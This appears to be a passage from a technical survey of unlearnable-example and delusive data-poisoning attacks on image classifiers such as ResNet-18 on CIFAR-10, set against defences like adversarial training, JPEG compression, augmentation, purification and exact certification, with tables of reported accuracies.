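Let $D$ be the clean distribution and $\hat D$ a perturbed one within the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around it. The adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat D)$ is the average, over the perturbed examples, of the highest loss within ε of each. For any classifier $f$,

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \;\le\; \max_{D' \in B_{W_\infty}(\hat D,\,\epsilon)} R_{\text{nat}}(f, D') \;=\; R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat D)$$

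The proof has three steps:

1. The distance is symmetric. The pairing that takes each clean example to its perturbed copy costs the same in reverse, so $D$ lies in the ball of radius ε around $\hat D$.
2. The highest average loss over that ball equals the adversarial risk. Every distribution in the ball pairs each perturbed example with a point at most ε away, where the loss cannot exceed the local maximum. Moving every example to its local maximum also gives a distribution in the ball, so the average can reach this value.
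3. Since $D$ is one of the distributions in the ball, its natural risk cannot exceed the highest one.

Suppose a perturbed cat photograph has a loss of 0.05 and the highest loss within ε of it is 0.9. The original photograph is also within ε, so its loss is at most 0.9. Adversarial training lowers the average of these upper bounds. The bound holds for every perturbation of size up to ε, including those from future attacks, and the method doesn't require identifying which examples the attacker changed.

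The bound also holds for networks with standard training, so the learner can test a network more reliably than by measuring its ordinary accuracy on held-out training data. If the network's error stays below 30% when the learner attacks it with PGD on the held-out photographs, its error on clean photographs is also below about 30%. However, PGD may miss the most damaging alteration, so the true limit can be higher than the measured one. Tao and colleagues suggest training methods with certified bounds for learners who need more certainty.

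### What the bound leaves open

The theorem guarantees a low natural risk only if the adversarial risk is low, and it does not guarantee a low adversarial risk. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 photograph "cat" has an error of 90% with or without an attack, so the bound is exact but too high to be useful.

The bound can also be loose. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on clean CIFAR-10 misclassified 18% of unaltered test photographs and 53% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. With clean data and a radius of 8/255, the theorem therefore guarantees only that this network's natural error is at most about 53%.

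Training also uses a finite set of examples, while the theorem compares distributions. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence relies on generalisation, for which they have no bound.

Finally, the learner has to know both ε and the right measure of distance. The measure made a large difference on the MNIST-CIFAR data, which join a handwritten digit to each photograph of a car or truck. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training on these data with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, but a VGG-16 scored only 51.6% when the digits were random. Tao and colleagues let the digits change completely but kept the photographs fixed. The same type of network then scored 91.2%, because it could no longer rely on the digits.

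### Results against six attacks

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, giving the attacker and the defender the same budget of 8/255. They also tried random noise and friendly adversarial training, a variant that stops each PGD search soon after the network misclassifies the photograph.

| Training data | Standard | Random noise | Adversarial | Friendly adversarial |
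|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% | 87.43% |
| Autoencoder of Feng and colleagues | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% | 85.51% |
| Towards a wrong class (P1) | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% | 86.05% |
| Towards the correct class (P2) | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% | 88.98% |
| Class-wise, wrong class (P3) | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% | 84.39% |
| Class-wise, correct class (P4) | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% | 84.22% |
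| Random class patterns (P5) | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% | 87.78% |

Adversarial training brought accuracy to between 82.84% and 86.74%, at most 2.3 points below its result on clean data. Most of the remaining gap to the 94.62% reached by standard training on clean data comes from adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy by about nine points even without an attack. Two of the attacks raised accuracy slightly above adversarial training's clean-data result, much as strengthened features did in the two-Gaussian model.

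Random noise helps much less than PGD, which searches for a direction that counters the perturbation. In 3,072 dimensions, a random pattern of plus and minus signs typically overlaps with a given pattern by less than 2%, so it cancels almost none of the perturbation.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. For random class patterns, it gives higher expected accuracy than standard training if the probability of an attack is above about 11%. For the weak P2 attack, the threshold is about 27%. A learner with a few hundred clean test photographs can avoid having to guess this probability by trying standard training first and switching methods if the test accuracy is poor.

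On SVHN, adding clean images also improved adversarial training, and Tao and colleagues recommend combining the two defences. They warn that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

### Choosing the radius

The theorem requires a radius at least as large as the attacker's budget, but a much smaller one is often enough to stop known attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Tao and colleagues found that the best radius was about 0.4 for the class-wise attacks P3 and P4 and about 0.25 for P1 and P2. A radius of about 0.1 removed most of the effect of the random class patterns.

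A radius that is too large keeps the guarantee but wastes accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained networks adversarially on photographs perturbed by PIL, their attack with a linear surrogate, at a budget of 8/255:

| Learner's radius | Clean data | PIL |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% |

The defence worked best here with half the attacker's budget. With twice the attacker's budget, accuracy was low even on clean data, so the defence lowered accuracy far more than the attack did.

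### Perturbations that resist adversarial training

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed an attack against learners who use a small radius. They noticed that error-minimising perturbations lower the loss only at the perturbed photograph. During adversarial training, the learner's PGD search moves away from that point and finds a high loss nearby, so the network still has something to learn. Their robust error-minimising perturbations aim to keep the loss low throughout the neighbourhood:

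$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\max_{\|a\|\le r}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+a),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The surrogate's parameters θ and the perturbation δ both lower the loss. The change $a$, which stands for the learner's PGD search with radius $r$, raises it. The random transformation $t$ stands for data augmentation. For each batch, the attacker repeats the first three of these steps several times and then takes the fourth:

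1. Apply several random transformations to the perturbed photographs.
2. For each version, use PGD to find the change $a$ that most raises the surrogate's loss.
3. Keep those changes fixed, average the gradients over the versions, and adjust δ to lower the loss.
4. Train the surrogate on a newly transformed version with a new worst-case change.

The radius $r$ must be smaller than ε. Otherwise, ignoring transformations, the inner search can restore the clean photograph by setting $a = -\delta$, so the loss cannot fall below its value on that photograph. The theorem of Tao and colleagues relies on the same fact.

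Fu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The last two columns show their perturbations with two values of $r$.

| Learner's radius | Clean | Error-minimising | Error-maximising, class-targeted | Neural tangent | Robust, $r$ = 2/255 | Robust, $r$ = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% | 20.60% | 27.09% |
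| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% | 22.60% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% | 25.41% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% | 46.18% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% | 75.14% | 48.16% |

A radius of one eighth of the attacker's budget restored accuracy to 92.16% against error-maximising perturbations, but even a radius of half the budget left accuracy at 48.16% against the robust perturbations. These results do not contradict the theorem, because every radius in the table is smaller than ε, but they show that a learner cannot assume that a small radius will work just because it defeated earlier attacks.

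The random transformations are essential. Without them, a learner with a radius of 4/255 reached 89.41% test accuracy, almost the same as on clean data. The attack also depends on the learner's architecture, and it lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy only from 83.27% to 81.48%. Liu and colleagues needed about 15 hours to perturb CIFAR-10 this way, compared with 28 minutes for ordinary error-minimising perturbations.

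Fu and colleagues also tested datasets in which only some of the photographs were perturbed. When 80% were perturbed and the learner's radius was 2/255, training on the full dataset gave 82.98% accuracy and training on the clean 20% alone gave 83.37%, so the perturbed photographs did not help. With a radius of 4/255, adding the perturbed photographs raised accuracy from 79.41% to 88.09%.

In 2023, Rui Wen and colleagues designed perturbations that entangle the features of different classes. The overlap makes the classes hard to separate, even with adversarial training at a radius equal to the attacker's budget. This is consistent with the theorem, because the adversarial risk on such data can be high.

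Cai and colleagues obtained the most extreme result. Their perturbations left a ResNet-18 with 10.80% accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 84.99% when the same procedure used clean training data. The clean-data figure is close to what Tao and colleagues measured with a radius of 8/255. If the training radius was indeed at least as large as the attacker's budget, the theorem implies that the network's adversarial error on new photographs perturbed in the same way was at least 89%. The learner could have detected the failure by measuring this error, but would still have needed another defence.

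### Attacks on robustness

Some learners use adversarial training for its original purpose, to make a network resist adversarial examples after training. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* describes a "stability attack" on these learners. The attacker perturbs the training data to lower robust accuracy, the accuracy on adversarially perturbed test inputs, and so aims to raise the adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}(f, D)$ rather than the natural risk $R_{\text{nat}}(f, D)$.

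As in the two-Gaussian model, the attack strengthens the non-robust features so that adversarial training no longer removes them. The attacker trains a surrogate adversarially for ten passes through the data, with a small radius of 2/255, then perturbs each photograph to lower the surrogate's loss on the correct label. The surrogate's slight robustness matters to the attack, which was strongest at 2/255 among the radii tested.

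The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the perturbations have a budget of 8/255, and AutoAttack uses the same limit.

| Training data | Learner's radius | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Error-minimising | 8/255 | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Error-maximising | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Stability attack | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
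| Stability attack | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The ordinary delusive attacks hardly changed robust accuracy. The stability attack lowered it by more than 11 points but raised natural accuracy by six, so someone who checked only natural accuracy would think the data were unusually good. With standard training, the same perturbations lowered natural accuracy from 94.23% to 75.92%.

A radius of 2ε is always enough to keep the guarantee. At test time, an adversary can move a clean photograph by ε, and the perturbed training copy may lie up to ε away in the opposite direction. The two points are therefore at most 2ε apart, which gives

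$$R_{\text{adv}}^{\epsilon}(f, D) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}^{2\epsilon}(f, \hat D)$$

In practice, the best radius was 14/255, or 1.75ε. It restored robust accuracy but lowered natural accuracy to 80.00%. Other remedies helped less. Blurring the training images, for example, raised robust accuracy only from 35.44% to 40.07%.

### Greyscale and JPEG compression

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson showed in 2023 that learners can often do without it by compressing the photographs before training. Converting them to greyscale removes perturbations that consist of colour differences, and JPEG compression removes fine detail. JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, with the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. A lower quality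 setting means coarser rounding.

Liu and colleagues repeated this test in 2026. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Perturbation | No compression | Greyscale | JPEG 90 | JPEG 30 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.45% | 88.84% | 90.99% | 87.67% | 83.90% |
| Error-minimising | 24.82% | 89.15% | 25.75% | 70.94% | 80.94% |
| Robust error-minimising | 23.24% | 69.35% | 67.21% | 83.56% | 82.79% |
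| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 19.11% | 19.38% | 20.10% | 84.01% | 83.14% |
| Self-ensemble | 8.94% | 9.61% | 12.18% | 87.08% | 82.43% |
| Neural tangent | 30.22% | 70.55% | 41.57% | 67.31% | 74.64% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 38.38% | 53.53% | 87.64% | 83.35% |
| Synthetic patches | 23.92% | 82.79% | 26.17% | 40.20% | 79.34% |
| PIL | 12.87% | 17.01% | 35.26% | 58.37% | 76.71% |

Converting images to greyscale fully undoes the error-minimising attack but has almost no effect on error-maximising perturbations. JPEG compression at quality 30 shows nearly the opposite pattern. It restores accuracy to 87.64% under autoregressive perturbations, which depend on exact relations between neighbouring pixels, but only to 40.20% under synthetic patches, which are uniform squares, a coarse structure that JPEG preserves well. The robust perturbations of Fu and colleagues resist adversarial training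 but lose much of their effect under JPEG compression, even at quality 90.

A learner who does not know which attack was used can choose a compression quality of 10. Accuracy was then at least 74.64% under all eight attacks. Compression at this quality lowered accuracy on clean data by 7.6 points, compared with 10.9 points for adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 in the same paper, and it takes hardly any time.

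Liu and colleagues suggest that PIL and the synthetic patches survive JPEG compression better because linear separability is a more fundamental basis for an attack. The table only partly supports this, since error-minimising perturbations are also linearly separable, yet JPEG compression at quality 30 restored accuracy to 70.94%. The spatial scale of the pattern may matter more than its linear separability.

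### Augmentation, purification and detection

Augmentation changes the training photographs at random in each pass, which can disrupt a perturbation's pattern. UEraser, a method from 2023, makes several augmented versions of each photograph and trains on the one with the highest loss. A shortcut keeps the loss low, so the version with the highest loss is probably one in which the shortcut no longer works.

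Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, try to learn which augmentations to apply instead. They train a surrogate on the perturbed data until it relies on the shortcut, then keep it fixed. They use gradient ascent to search for combinations of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and changing colours, that most raise the surrogate's loss. Destroying the picture would also raise the loss, so they keep it recognisable by penalising changes to its pixels and to the features a second network extracts from it. For the first 50 of 200 passes through the data, the learner's network trains on whichever of several versions of a picture has the highest loss, as in UEraser.

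The learned combinations come from data with error-minimising perturbations. As a control, Dang and colleagues also chose operations from the same set at random.

| Perturbation | Learned | Random | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Self-ensemble | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| Neural tangent | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Autoencoder | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |
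| Autoregressive | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |

Learning the combinations helped when the perturbations matched those used in the search. On neural tangent perturbations, a new search using data with those perturbations raised accuracy from 54.95% to 85.88%. But UEraser, with its three fixed types of change, beat both the learned combinations in every row and the result of the new search, so a learner who does not know the attack has little reason to prefer the newer method.

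UEraser's results vary widely between papers. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured test accuracy of 45.83% under autoregressive perturbations and 22.79% under self-ensemble ones, compared with 89.36% and 89.74% here. They trained for 80 passes instead of 200, which may explain part of the difference.

Purification replaces each photograph with a cleaner version. One method uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into natural images. The learner adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, and the model then removes both. ECLIPSE, a defence that uses this method, restored accuracy to between 82% and 88% under most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested. An autoencoder can also purify photographs by compressing each one to a short code and reconstructing it, which tends to lose the perturbation. In tests by Cai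 and colleagues, an autoencoder called D-VAE restored accuracy to 91.42% under error-minimising perturbations and 91.77% under autoregressive ones, compared with 93.29% on clean data.

Purification is easier when the learner has some photographs both with and without the perturbation. BridgePure (2025) trains a diffusion model on such pairs to turn perturbed photographs into clean ones. The learner can obtain the pairs, for example, by submitting their own pictures to a public protection tool, so offering the tool to everyone also helps learners remove its perturbations.

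When the attacker has changed every photograph, detection is mainly useful as a warning that the learner needs another defence. Two signs of an attack are an unusually low training loss and a linear classifier that fits the training photographs perfectly. The linear test would miss autoregressive perturbations, which are not linearly separable. Cai and colleagues tested a defence that combines detection with purification. Accuracy was 88.01% under error-minimising perturbations and 64.34% under synthetic patches.

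### Attacks built to survive these defences

Cai and colleagues designed their 2026 attack, FUSE, after finding that a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, weakened several earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10, filtering raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.54% to 54.16% under synthetic patches. But under error-minimising perturbations, accuracy rose only from 16.42% to 23.56%, so the weakness is less general than they suggest.

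FUSE trains a generator to spread the perturbation over coarse and fine structure. At each step, the attacker uses a Fourier transform to split the perturbed photograph into spatial frequencies, deletes a random band and requires the surrogate to recognise the correct class from the rest. The perturbation then has to work whichever band the learner removes. A further term rewards high spectral entropy,

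$$H(\delta) = -\sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log P(u,v)$$

where $P(u,v)$ is the share of the perturbation's energy at frequency $(u,v)$. The entropy is low when a few frequencies hold all the energy and high when the energy is spread out. The attacker also trains the coarse and fine parts to support each other's effect.

With the low-pass filter, accuracy under FUSE was 10.13%. Without the random deletion during training, it was 57.35%, so the deletion accounts for most of FUSE's resistance. D-VAE, which worked well against older attacks, left accuracy at 12.23%. FUSE's clearest weakness is heavy compression. When Cai and colleagues combined the filter with JPEG compression, accuracy was 31.60% at quality 30 and 54.56% at quality 10, compared with 82.24% for clean photographs at quality 10. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model, as described earlier, is a much better defence.

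DUNE, the attack by Wang and colleagues, combines two perturbations. One is an error-maximising perturbation towards a fixed wrong class, computed against five saved copies of a surrogate. The other shifts the red, green and blue values of every photograph in a class by fixed amounts, one for each colour. A uniform shift has no fine detail for compression or diffusion to remove. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

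| Defence | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Autoregressive | One pixel | Class-wise blur | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 31.41% | 11.68% | 25.32% | 25.48% | 13.26% |
| Adversarial training | 69.72% | 82.81% | 83.80% | 40.28% | 49.32% | 24.96% |
| UEraser | 82.08% | 66.46% | 45.83% | 46.55% | 40.78% | 19.55% |
| Greyscale | 89.09% | 20.99% | 38.87% | 27.33% | 22.89% | 10.18% |
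| JPEG | 78.91% | 81.32% | 81.33% | 80.87% | 43.31% | 28.88% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.07% | 86.33% | 87.16% | 61.47% | 34.18% | 57.49% |

DUNE resists more of these defences than the other attacks do, but it also makes larger changes. Its first perturbation uses the whole budget of 8/255, and it then adds a colour shift that is limited by image-quality scores rather than by ε. The bound of Tao and colleagues therefore does not apply to a learner who uses a radius of 8/255. The class-wise blur, which is also hard to remove, exceeds the 8/255 limit by far more.

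Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, and the results suggest that the attack's resistance to the defences comes from the colour shift. With only the perturbation that stays within 8/255, computed against a single surrogate, adversarial training restored accuracy to 78.91% and JPEG compression restored it to 80.66%. With only the colour shift, accuracy was 42.47% under adversarial training and 47.25% under JPEG compression.

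A learner who suspects a colour shift can target it. Wang and colleagues rescaled each photograph's colour channels separately before JPEG compression, and accuracy under DUNE rose to 67.97%. This is still at least 11 points lower than the accuracy the same procedure achieved under each of six older attacks.

### Guarantees

All the attacks, and all the defences except adversarial training, are supported only by experiments. A guarantee for data owners would have to assume some limit on the learner, because no perturbation can ensure low accuracy for a learner who ignores the data and uses a pretrained model such as CLIP.

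In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2025), Derui Wang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on clean accuracy for networks whose parameters are close to those of a surrogate trained on the perturbed data, and they design perturbations that lower this limit. The guarantee doesn't cover networks whose parameters are further from the surrogate's. When Cai and colleagues tested the perturbations on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached only 2.62% accuracy with standard training. Training on low-pass filtered images raised this to 56.23%, compared with 63.20% for clean images with the same filter. The guarantee can still be correct, since training on the filtered data may lead to parameters outside the range it covers.

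A guarantee for learners would put an upper limit on the damage from any training set the attacker could have produced. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to calculate such a limit. Earlier methods, including the same researchers' Abstract Gradient Training, track a range of possible values for every parameter through each training step. The ranges always contain the true values, so the guarantee is valid, but they can become too wide to be useful.

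A model with one parameter θ shows how this happens. Let it learn from a single number $x$, which the attacker can set anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, by repeating the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.1\,(\theta - x)$$

θ starts at zero and moves towards $x$. After 50 steps, its possible values span a range of about 0.2. A crude calculation treats the two occurrences of θ in the update as if they could take different values within the range, so the calculated range grows by more than a tenth at each step and is about 23 wide after 50 steps. Practical methods are more careful, but the same kind of error accumulates over a long training run.

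Sosnin and colleagues avoid the error by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. For each example, a yes-or-no variable $s_i$ records whether the attacker changed it, and the features must satisfy

$$x_i - \epsilon s_i \;\le\; \tilde x_i \;\le\; x_i + \epsilon s_i$$

With fixed labels and no limit on how many $s_i$ equal one, this is exactly the set of delusive attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Further constraints describe every parameter update and the errors on the test examples. If a solver finds the optimum, the learner knows the greatest possible damage, and the solution contains the training set that causes it. The result holds only for one set of initial parameters and one order of the examples, so it does not cover a learner who shuffles the data differently.

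So far, the exact method works for small linear models. Neural networks need many more yes-or-no variables, because each hidden unit is either active or inactive for each example at each update. A network with ten hidden units that trains for 100 updates on batches of ten examples needs 10,000. The ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tao and colleagues has roughly 557,000 hidden units and processes about 7.5 million examples during training, so it would need about four trillion variables.
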